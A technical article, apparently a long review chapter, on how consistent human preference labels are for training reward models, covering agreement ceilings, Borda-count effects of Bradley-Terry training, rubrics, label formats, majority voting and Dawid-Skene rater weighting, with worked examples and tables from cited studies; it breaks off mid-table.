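Developers often test a reward model by counting how often it picks the same response as a rater. If 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, a model that always picks A will match a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time, and no model can do better on that pair. For a whole test set, the highest agreement a model can expect is the average share of raters who side with the majority on each pair.

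The agreement rate *A* between two raters from the same group puts limits on this ceiling:

$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 63% allows a ceiling anywhere from 63% to about 76%. The ceiling is highest if raters split in the same proportion on every pair, and lowest if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy ceiling for older test sets, such as Anthropic's helpfulness data and OpenAI's summaries, at 60–70%. Yet several reward models in the paper averaged about 75% over four older sets, including these two. The other two sets may have been easier, or the ceiling may be higher than the agreement rate suggests.

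RewardBench avoids much of this problem by using pairs with a checkable reason to prefer one response, such as a bug in the other. The leading open reward model in the 2024 paper scored 97.3% on reasoning and code, but 74.3% on the older test sets. A score near 75% can therefore result from inconsistent labels as much as from a weak model.

The ceiling applies to a reward model's agreement with raters, not to its correctness. If only 20% of raters notice an error and the rest prefer the flawed response, a model that always prefers the flawed response will agree with raters 80% of the time, while one that always prefers the correct response will agree only 20% of the time.

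The accuracy of Meta's reward models for Llama 2 depended heavily on how strongly the rater had preferred the chosen response:

| Strength of the rater's preference | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | Safety model on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
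| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Average accuracy can fall just because a test set contains more close pairs. If the four preference strengths, from strongest to weakest, made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the test set, the helpfulness model would score 70%. Reversing the proportions would lower its score to 62%.

Meta considered accuracy on clearly different responses the most important for improving its chat model. If raters call two responses close because they are about equally good, choosing the slightly worse one does little harm. Meta's view makes less sense if raters call them close because they missed a serious error in one.

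### When one score has to represent different preferences

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone knows what they want and nobody makes a mistake. This is how often each response wins:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

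If raters compare every pair equally often, a reward model trained on these labels will give B the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The reason is in the Bradley–Terry loss. At its minimum, each response's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so it must also have actually won more comparisons. The scores therefore rank responses by their average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this happens whenever labels depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was.

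With C's score set to 0, the best fit gives A a score of about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The reward model would predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. B scores higher only because of its wins over C, and without C in the data, A would score higher. A team can therefore change which response the model scores higher by changing which pairs it asks raters to compare.

Random flips also preserve the Borda count's ordering of a whole set of responses, not just a single pair. With a flip rate of *e*, each average becomes (1−2*e*) times its old value plus *e*. At 20% flips, the averages for A, B and C are 56%, 62% and 32%, in the same order as before.

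B may be the fairer compromise, because 40% of raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as A does here. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developers want from the model, but standard training favors B either way.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing this information and 20% gain 10, including it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but 80% of users would still label the answer without it as better.

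They prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the order of average benefits. Standard training recovers that order if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with mild conditions on that distribution. Ordinary wavering might meet those conditions, but a division that affects only some responses, such as the one over grant information, doesn't.

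Raters could also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop from 70% to 40%, and A would win with 60%. Most raters have no reason to do this, but people with a stake in what a chatbot says about a product or a politician might.

The proof assumes enough data to compare all the responses, and a reward model that can give each one any score. In practice, a prompt may have only two responses, and the reward model has to generalize from other prompts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also points out that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while language models can write an enormous range of responses and change as training continues. The Borda count therefore predicts the kind of compromise training makes better than it predicts the exact scores of a large reward model.

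Siththaranjan and colleagues found such a compromise in a test on real labels from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Some raters had to choose the more helpful of two responses, and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each set of labels and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
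|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Raters in both groups could follow their instructions perfectly and still produce this result, because the reward model was trained on the combined data without information about which instructions applied. The middle figure of 25.1% would fit many ways of averaging the two goals, so the experiment doesn't test the Borda count specifically. Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety models for Llama 2 because these goals can conflict.

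### Decisive scores on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models are less decisive about pairs that divide raters. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using the majority labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. For each pair, they recorded the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the response the model scored higher. They also had an LLM judge (a language model that compares responses in place of a human rater) pick a winner or call a tie.

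| Raters' verdict | Reward model's average prediction, MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | LLM judge picked a winner, MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 79% | 75% | 73% | 65% |
| Diverging preferences | 80% | 72% | 74% | 57% |
| Mostly called a tie | 66% | 67% | 43% | 52% |

The reward models were less confident about ties, so they could detect some pairs of similar quality. But they were nearly as decisive about diverging pairs as about pairs that raters agreed on. The LLM judge was somewhat less decisive about diverging pairs in HelpSteer2, but not when raters had strong preferences on both sides (65%).

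Majority labels explain part of this, because they record a three-to-one vote the same way as a unanimous one. Training on every individual label should help, because a three-to-one vote then corresponds to a gap of only 1.1 between the two responses' scores. Zhang and colleagues also trained models this way and tested whether small gaps identified pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite responses. These models scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

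A single score may not show how much raters disagree. A response that half of raters score 1 and half score 5 has the same average as one that everybody scores 3. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that repeated human ratings often form separate clusters or opposite poles, so the average can be a score that few raters would give. Reward models that predict a spread of scores are one attempt to preserve information about this disagreement.

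Some of the reward model's decisiveness may be justified. If raters disagree on a pair only because one of them made a mistake, a reward model trained on thousands of other pairs may be right to ignore that vote. Decisiveness is more worrying when raters disagree because of taste or values, since training on such a reward pushes the language model towards the majority's choice about as strongly as if everyone had agreed.

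### Refusals and clarifying questions in benchmarks

A developer may want its model to refuse a doubtful request or ask what the user meant when reasonable people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges tend to score such models lower. On MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed about which response was better, and where one response complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

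The judge also preferred refusals that suggested a solution or encouraged the user to seek professional help. These usually won, while refusals that simply said the model couldn't comply won only 22% of the time. For underspecified prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked for clarification. A score for a single reply doesn't include the better answer that a clarifying question might make possible in the next one.

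To see whether this affects an actual benchmark, Zhang and colleagues examined WildBench, which uses an LLM judge to score answers to real users' requests. They used one of their reward models to find the 50 prompts (5%) likely to divide raters most, and read them all. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. Another 8 prompts were underspecified. At least one model asked for clarification in 6 of those, and the response asking for clarification lost in 5.

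These counts are small, and the researchers chose the most divisive prompts, so the effect on a model's overall WildBench score may be slight. The counts also don't show that refusing was the better choice in any particular case. But a developer who used these scores to choose between two versions of a model would have a reason to pick the one that refuses less and asks fewer questions, even where human raters were divided.

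## Do clearer criteria and better label formats make raters agree?

Removing a cause of disagreement before collecting labels is easier than finding it afterwards. A team can ask raters about one quality at a time, have them write critiques, change the answer options, give them a checklist, or tell them what the user wanted. In the best direct comparison, asking about helpfulness and safety separately raised agreement by five to seven points. Switching between ratings and pairwise choices made little difference. Some changes raise agreement by no longer asking raters to judge something difficult, which makes the labels more consistent but not necessarily better.

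### Judging helpfulness and safety separately

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns about the law, while the other answers the question. Raters who must pick the better response have to weigh safety against helpfulness, and they may weigh them differently. If they instead judge helpfulness and safety separately, they can agree that the second response is more helpful and the first is safer.

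In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected labels for the same responses in both ways. The last column of the table shows what each agreement rate would imply if all pairs were equally hard and raters erred independently.

| Question | Two raters agree | One rater picks the better response |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 61.65% | 74% |
| Which is more helpful? | 69.00% | 81% |
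| Which is safer? | 66.53% | 79% |

Raters no longer had to weigh helpfulness against safety, which probably explains part of the gain. But even raters who weigh the two identically could agree more when asked about each separately. If one response is much more helpful and the other much safer, the responses may be nearly equal overall even though they differ greatly on each criterion.

Researchers also agreed with at least 90% of the separate labels they inspected, compared with fewer than 80% of the joint ones. However, a batch needed 90% agreement to be accepted, so the higher figure may partly reflect the rejection of weaker batches.

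Separate questions might not bring the same gain in another project. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from an overlapping team, also used them. Its raters agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, about the same as for the joint question in Safe RLHF. But the two projects used different responses, and BeaverTails has no published agreement rate for joint labels, so separation may still have helped there.

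Separate questions also leave someone else to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness (*R*) and another to score harm (*C*), then trained the language model to solve

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le t$$

The harm score is positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones, and *t* is a limit on its average. During training, a multiplier gives harm more weight when the average is above the limit and less when it is below. The researchers set the limit at 0 in the first of three rounds and at −3 in the other two. They also tried fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and found that very high or low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other.

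In both versions, researchers decide the trade-off. They can change the limit without collecting new labels, and other people can see and criticise it. But researchers can no longer tell from the data which response raters would have chosen overall. If agreement on helpfulness were unrelated to agreement on safety, two raters would match on both questions in only 46% of pairs.

### Clearer definitions can leave out the hard part

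During the first two weeks of labeling for BeaverTails, raters judged the safety of each response and ranked the responses in a single pass. They often disagreed with the researchers about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question, which made much of the ranking data unusable. The sharpest disagreements were about whether an incorrect answer is harmful and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control.

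Ji and colleagues then split the work into two stages. Raters first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the responses separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. Raters' agreement with researchers in quality-control tests rose by about 15%, but these tests didn't measure how often raters agreed with each other. Raters also had two weeks' more experience by then, which may account for some of the improvement.

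The new instructions also removed some difficult judgments. Raters had to rank every safe response above every unsafe one, so the safety labels decided the order in any pair that contained one of each. When judging helpfulness, raters had to ignore both safety and correctness ("we do not consider Honesty!" in the guide's words). Errors counted only if they concerned safety, law or morality, and then as harm. Under these rules, raters would label a false account of what happened on 6 January 2021 as safe and bad advice about eating 4,000 mg of salt as unsafe.

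Raters who follow this guide have fewer facts to check, so missed errors should cause fewer disagreements. But the helpfulness labels then do little to train a model to be accurate. A team that wants accuracy would need to add a third question about it, and raters would still have to find the errors to answer it.

Very detailed definitions can also produce consistent labels that most people would probably find absurd. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a UCLA project that classified violence on television. The researchers focused on getting raters to agree, and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

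Kraus and Kroll recommend clear, short tasks with practice rounds, but advise against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively. They suggest running a small pilot, then checking whether each disagreement came from a mistake, an unclear instruction or a personal judgment. Clearer instructions can fix the first two, but using them to force agreement on personal judgments would hide a difference between raters.

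### Agreement with written critiques

In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added written feedback to preference labels for text, images, audio and video. People and models such as GPT-4o wrote the feedback, which assessed each response's strengths and weaknesses and suggested improvements.

The team sampled 100 pairs for each of eight tasks and had ten raters compare the responses.

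| Input and output | Agreement without feedback | With feedback | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 73.2% | 74.1% | +0.9 |
| Text and image to text | 62.5% | 70.5% | +8.0 |
| Text to image | 63.2% | 69.2% | +6.0 |
| Text and image to text and image | 62.7% | 68.3% | +5.6 |
| Text and video to text | 62.1% | 67.2% | +5.1 |
| Text to video | 60.8% | 65.8% | +5.0 |
| Text and audio to text | 61.8% | 68.6% | +6.8 |
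| Text to audio | 58.7% | 64.3% | +5.6 |

With critiques added, agreement rose by an average of 6 points (±2.1) on the seven tasks with images, audio or video. For text alone it rose by less than a point, which is smaller than that margin. The results therefore give little support for adding critiques to ordinary text comparisons.

The explanation for the larger gains depends on who writes the critique. If several raters read the same critique, they can all notice the fault it describes, as probably happened when OpenAI's raters compared critiques of code with descriptions of the inserted bugs in hand. But if the critique is wrong, raters who trust it may agree on a mistake. If raters independently write their own critiques, agreement could rise because each rater looks more carefully.

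Writing reasons doesn't guarantee high agreement. The raters in HelpSteer2-Preference justified each choice in writing, and their raw labels had a weighted kappa of only 0.489. But even if written reasons don't raise agreement, they can help a team tell whether two raters disagreed because one missed an error or because their tastes differ. Someone classifying disagreements from the responses alone has to guess.

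### Ratings, pairwise choices and ties

Many teams use pairwise choices because they expect people to find comparing two responses easier than scoring one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs from Anthropic's data. Two students judged each pair in two formats at different times. In one format they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other they chose the first response, the second or neither, and marked how much better their choice was. To compare the formats directly, the researchers also worked out which response each student's ratings favoured.

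| Measure of agreement between raters | Separate ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, counting "neither" as a third option | 54% | 59% |
| No opposite winners | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa for the verdict | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa for the original scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Each format does better on two of the four measures, and the last row compares different scales. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that pairwise data are better, and these figures support that conclusion. But they deliberately left "quality" undefined, so the result doesn't show how the formats would compare if raters had precise criteria.

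They also argue that ratings and choices measure different things. One reason they give is that large disagreements mostly occurred on different pairs in the two formats. But raters who waver could disagree on different pairs each time even if the format stayed the same. Repeating one format would show how much of the difference comes from wavering.

In the same data, verdicts differed more between students than between formats. A student's verdicts in the two formats had a weighted kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.38 and 0.40 for two students using the same format. So the format affected some labels, but much of each student's judgment carried over.

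Removing the "neither" option can raise the agreement rate even though it adds noise. Students chose "neither" 20% of the time. Combined with the agreement rates, this means two students picked the same winner on 50% of pairs, opposite winners on 19%, and "neither" at least once on the remaining 31%. If every "neither" became a coin toss, students would agree on half of that 31%, and the overall agreement rate would rise from 59% to about 66%. Kappa would fall from 0.36 to 0.31 because students would agree more often by chance.

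In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues gave raters no tie option, so that they would commit to a choice and look for small differences. They found that 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had an overall preference, and took this as evidence that comparisons can pick up finer differences than a five-point scale.

That is plausible, but the team's way of combining labels could produce the same result from random choices. Suppose raters see no difference between two responses and each marks one as "slightly better" at random. The team used only the three most similar labels for each pair, so any three matching labels produced an overall preference. Three raters all match by chance 25% of the time. At least three of four raters match 62.5% of the time, and at least three of five always do. Since three to five raters judged each pair, chance alone could account for the 45.5%.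 A better test would be to show the pairs to new raters and see whether they prefer the same responses.

The two formats were also similarly useful for training. On RewardBench, a reward model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, one trained on pairwise winners scored 91.5, and one that gave more weight to stronger preferences scored 92.7. Recording how strong a preference is may therefore be useful, even though raters often disagree about the strength.

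A tie can mean that two responses are equally good, equally bad or too hard to check. HelpSteer2-Preference had an option for pairs in which neither response was valid, and raters could skip tasks they couldn't judge. BeaverTails asked raters how certain they were. Recording these cases separately lets a team send hard-to-check pairs to a specialist and treat equal pairs as ties. But this only works if raters know when they can't judge, and in the earlier studies of missed errors, many raters were confident and wrong.

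### One pair with and without a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a rater checks a response against one by one. Suppose a user asks, "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" Two responses both explain the usual rule and suggest asking for a list of deductions. Response A also says that the details depend on where the user lives. Response B includes a draft letter but assumes that the user lives in California. Without a rubric, one rater might choose B for the letter and another might choose A because it doesn't guess the location.

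| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes damage from ordinary wear | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the rules depend on location | 6 | Yes | No |
| Suggests asking for a list of deductions | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a draft letter | 2 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 19 | 15 |

With this rubric, both raters should mark the same boxes and A should win. But that is partly because the rubric's author decided how much a letter is worth. If the letter had a weight of 7, B would win 20 to 19. The raters would agree just as well with either weight, so their agreement can't show which weight is right.

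*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 1,100 legal and financial tasks. Professionals in these fields wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task and gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults. Every criterion had to cover one thing, have a yes-or-no answer, and include all the information needed to apply it. No two criteria could penalise the same mistake. To make the weights more consistent, the experts first chose a level of importance, such as "slightly important", and then a number within its range.

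These rules address several causes of disagreement. If a criterion includes the correct figure, a rater doesn't have to know it or look it up. The weights settle trade-offs in advance, and a rater can't forget a requirement that is on the list. But the author has to get the figures, weights and requirements right, since an error in a criterion will affect every rater who uses it.

Independent experts agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid, but when two experts marked responses to 101 tasks, their kappa was only 0.589. The two figures can't be compared directly because only kappa corrects for chance agreement. If responses met half of the criteria, a kappa of 0.589 would mean the experts gave the same mark about 79% of the time. People can agree that an answer should "explain the main tax risk" but disagree about whether one sentence is enough.

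A kappa of 0.589 is respectable for difficult professional work, but it doesn't show how much the rubrics helped. Measuring that would require the same experts to judge the same responses with and without the rubrics.

### Does agreement on each criterion produce agreement on the winner?

A rubric with fixed weights stops raters from disagreeing because they weigh the criteria differently, but small marking errors can still change the winner.

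Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and each rater gets 10% of the marks wrong at random. Two raters then agree on 82% of individual marks, slightly more than PRBench's experts would if responses met half of the criteria. Response A actually meets seven criteria. The table shows how often the raters reach the same overall verdict, counting a tie as a third possible verdict.

| Criteria that response B really meets | Agreement on each mark | Agreement on the verdict |
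|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 95% |
| 5 | 82% | 67% |
| 6 | 82% | 44% |

When response A meets many more rubric criteria than response B, most marking errors don't change the verdict, so raters agree on the winner more often than on individual criteria. When A leads by only one criterion, a single wrong mark can produce a tie and two can reverse the result. A rubric therefore doesn't remove the effect of a small quality gap. As responses improve and meet more of the same criteria, raters could agree less about the winner even if they mark each criterion as reliably as before.

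Real marking errors are unlikely to be independent. A rater who reads "explains" strictly may mark both responses down on several criteria, which would often leave the winner unchanged. A rater who misunderstands one response may get several of its marks wrong, which would be more likely to change the winner. A project should therefore measure agreement on both the marks and the winner. If raters agree on most marks but not on the winner, more precise criteria may help less than accepting that the two responses are close.

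### Stating what the user wants before labelling

When a prompt is underspecified, a rubric's author can only guess which reading the user intended. Adding "reply only with what the terminal would display" to the earlier PostgreSQL request would make the intended reading clear. For the deposit question, a team could add the user's location and whether the user wants a quick answer or a letter to send.

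Clarification can remove only part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found underspecified prompts in only about a fifth of diverging pairs, and diverging pairs were a minority of all pairs. Clearer prompts could therefore resolve disagreements on at most about 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. The actual share would be smaller because many of these pairs also had other causes of disagreement.

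For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues encouraged experts to include the relevant jurisdiction in their questions, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. About 30% of the tasks have more than one turn, which let experts add context or clarify what they meant. PRBench's raters therefore had less to guess about than raters who see only a stranger's short question.

Knowing the purpose of a request doesn't settle every preference. In the small retest described earlier, people failed to repeat about a third of their choices, even though they were comparing answers to their own questions. Stating the purpose can help a rater who misread the request, but not one who has no firm preference between the two answers.

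If raters see a clarification, the reward model's training data should include it. For example, half of the raters might be told that a user who asks "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" wants a quick answer, and the other half that the user wants a letter. If the team stores only the question, the raters' labels will conflict and the data won't include the reason. Training only on clarified prompts causes a different problem, because many users will send only the short version. A team could keep both, using the clarified prompts to compare answers and the originals to judge whether the model should answer, cover several possibilities or ask a question first.

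## Do more raters, or better ones, make labels more consistent?

A majority vote among several raters makes labels more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only if each rater is right more often than wrong and the raters don't all make the same mistakes. It is harder to test whether better raters help, because teams usually judge raters by how often they agree with others, such as the researchers or other raters. Some of the highest published agreement figures also come from datasets whose creators removed labels that disagreed.

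### What a majority vote adds

If each rater independently picks the better response with probability *p*, the chance that a majority of *n* raters picks it (for odd *n*) is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| One rater is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% |
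| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

Voting helps most on moderately hard pairs. When two responses are nearly equal and each rater is right 55% of the time, a vote among nine raters improves accuracy by only seven points, and a team would need about 160 raters to reach 90%.

In the last row, most raters prefer the worse response, as they might if it contained an error that few of them noticed. A panel of three then picks the better response less often than a single rater does, and a panel of nine picks it even less often. But the labels become more consistent. Two single raters would agree 52% of the time, and two separate panels of nine 61% of the time.

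The table assumes that raters make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose instead that 30% of pairs contain an error that every rater misses, and everyone judges the rest correctly. Each rater is still right 70% of the time, but a majority vote is also right only 70% of the time, however many raters there are.

Real raters make partly correlated errors. In Wen and colleagues' study, two raters' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63 with each other and 0.49 with the truth. After accounting for both raters tracking the truth, their errors correlate at about 0.51. If errors correlate at ρ, the vote share of even an unlimited number of raters is about as uncertain as that of 1/ρ independent raters, which is roughly two for these programs.

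Extra raters can't remove a difference in taste either. If a share *p* of people firmly prefer response A, the share among *m* randomly chosen raters has variance *p*(1−*p*)/*m* (*Judging with Confidence*, 2025). When *p* is 60%, the typical error is 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 points with 100. More raters measure the 60–40 split more precisely, but two raters chosen at random still agree only 52% of the time. Measuring whether groups of raters are polarised also takes more people than picking a winner. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that up to 20 raters per item were enough for a reasonably reliable estimate, but some uncertainty remained however many raters were added.

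### How many raters make a score reliable

Broukhim and colleagues measured how reliability grows with the number of raters. They took 100 conversations from PRISM and had people score two replies to each on a hidden scale from 1 to 100. About nine people read each reply, and about nine others heard it spoken by a synthetic voice.

Their main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies and not from the raters or chance. A single rater had an ICC of 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio. A standard formula predicts the reliability of an average over *k* raters from the single-rater value *R*₁:

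$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

| Raters per reply | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Broukhim and colleagues class reliability as moderate from 0.5 and good from 0.75. By that standard, moderate reliability takes three raters for audio and four for text. Nine raters, at nine times the cost of one, reach good reliability for audio but fall just short for text. The difference between audio and text could be due to chance.

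These figures are for the scores of individual replies, while a preference label depends on the difference between two scores. An average score can separate good replies from bad ones across the whole set and still be a poor guide to which of two similar replies is better. With about nine people scoring each reply, the readers and the listeners favoured the same reply in only 53 of 100 conversations. Broukhim and colleagues attribute this to the change of format. Comparing the readers with a second panel of readers would show how much of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about close pairs.

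They also suggest assigning two raters to easier pairs and three to the rest. Where a language model gave the two replies very different scores, one person's rating matched the full panel's winner 76–78% of the time, and the result stabilized with about two raters. Where the model's scores were closest, one rating matched the panel only 49–52% of the time. Using two raters instead of three cuts the cost of rating the easier pairs by a third. On the hardest pairs, the third rater may not help much because, by the majority-vote formula, three raters who are each right half the time are no more accurate than one.

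### Weighting raters by their estimated reliability

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for weighting raters when nobody knows the right answers. As *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of labelled video clips, describes it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Use everyone's labels to guess the correct answer for each item, for example by majority vote.
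2. Compare each rater's labels with those guesses to estimate how often she makes each kind of error.
3. Work out the most likely answers again, this time taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

For step 3, the probability that item *i* has true label *k* is

$$p_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,\ell_{ij}}$$

π_*k* is how common label *k* is overall, and ℓ_*ij* is the label that rater *j* gave. *C*^(*j*) is a table of how often that rater gives each label when the true label is *k*. The formula multiplies the raters' probabilities together, so, like the majority-vote table, it relies on their errors being independent.

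Suppose the method estimates that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The first chooses response A and the other two choose B. If both answers are equally common, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

The method therefore gives A an 80% chance of being the better response, although B won the vote.

In simulations, weighting raters by their estimated reliability, as Dawid–Skene does, works well. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4%. Replacing the two bad raters with mediocre ones cut Dawid–Skene's advantage to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which used simulated raters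 to score AI systems, also found that majority voting got much worse as the share of bad raters rose to 40%, while Dawid–Skene kept the lowest error.

Every item in these simulations has one correct label, but a preference pair may not have one, and the method cannot distinguish a mistake from a minority preference. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes its measure of reliability as "a popularity contest for labels".

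In a hypothetical example, ten raters judge 100 pairs. In 50 pairs, one response has an obvious error, and everyone chooses the other. In the other 50, the responses differ only in length, and six raters always prefer the shorter one and four the longer one. The majority vote picks the shorter response every time, so the method estimates that the six are always right and the four are right half the time. A vote from a rater who is right half the time multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.5, or 1, so the four have no influence on any pair. Their votes will still have no influence if they later notice a factual error that the other six miss.

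If all 100 pairs differed only in length, the four raters would seem to the method to be wrong every time. It would then count each of their votes for a long response as evidence for the short one, and give a near-certain answer where people split 60–40. Much of the method's advantage in the first simulation came from identifying raters who were usually wrong, but in preference data it can't distinguish them from raters with unusual but consistent tastes.

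A team can reduce this danger by estimating raters' reliability only from pairs with a known answer, such as those with a planted error. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) similarly used 400 human-checked labels to set the starting error rates when combining labels from two language models. For preferences, the known answers would have to concern facts, because a test of taste would again penalise raters for disagreeing with whoever wrote it.

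### Screening and training raters

For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested candidate labelers before hiring them. It measured how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank several responses. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts for the researchers to score, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI aimed for 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but used its judgment to decide whom to hire.

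Anthropic did not screen raters for agreement when it built its 2022 assistant. Screening might have raised the raters' 63% agreement with its researchers, because it selects people who judge as the researchers do. It is less clear that screening makes raters agree more with each other. OpenAI's screened raters agreed with each other slightly less often than a second group who had not taken the screening test.

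*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared trained and untrained raters on 209 pairs of responses from a model made by Baichuan, a Chinese AI company. The trained raters were well-educated staff who had been through several rounds of training in labelling, and the untrained raters were hired from the general public. The two groups gave the same verdict, either a winner or a tie, on 70% of pairs and picked opposite winners on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

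For pairs with a winner, Yan and colleagues also report that the two groups chose the same response 77% of the time and opposite responses 6.5% of the time. These figures don't add up to 100%, so the rest must be pairs where only one group picked a winner. When both groups picked a winner, they chose the same response about 92% of the time (77 out of 83.5). Training seems to have affected when raters called a tie far more than which response they preferred. The comparison measures only agreement between the groups, so it doesn't show whether trained raters agree with each other more than untrained ones do.

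In principle, MultiPref allows a comparison between ordinary raters and screened experts, because two of each judged every pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups still gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

Jha concludes that the choice of rater group has a large effect on individual labels. But random errors could produce the same 9.2% even if the groups were identical. If all four raters independently picked the better response 82% of the time, with no ties, two groups of two would choose opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where both groups were unanimous. Regrouping the same labels so that each group has one expert and one ordinary rater would test this. If opposite winners were just as common, expertise would not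 explain them.

The six models in the dataset ranked in the same order with either group's labels. Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models over the same range would have an 86% chance of differing between the groups. Averaging over thousands of pairs hides many individual reversals, but a reward model trains on the individual labels.

### Experts and lay people on emotional support

Expertise makes a clearer difference when raters have to identify something specific. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Raters looked for signs that a reply soothed the user, offered another way of seeing the situation (reframing), or endorsed the user's account of who was to blame and why. Two clinically trained raters judged 60 replies, and 94 members of the public judged those 60 and 30 more,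 with about three people per reply.

| Comparison | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
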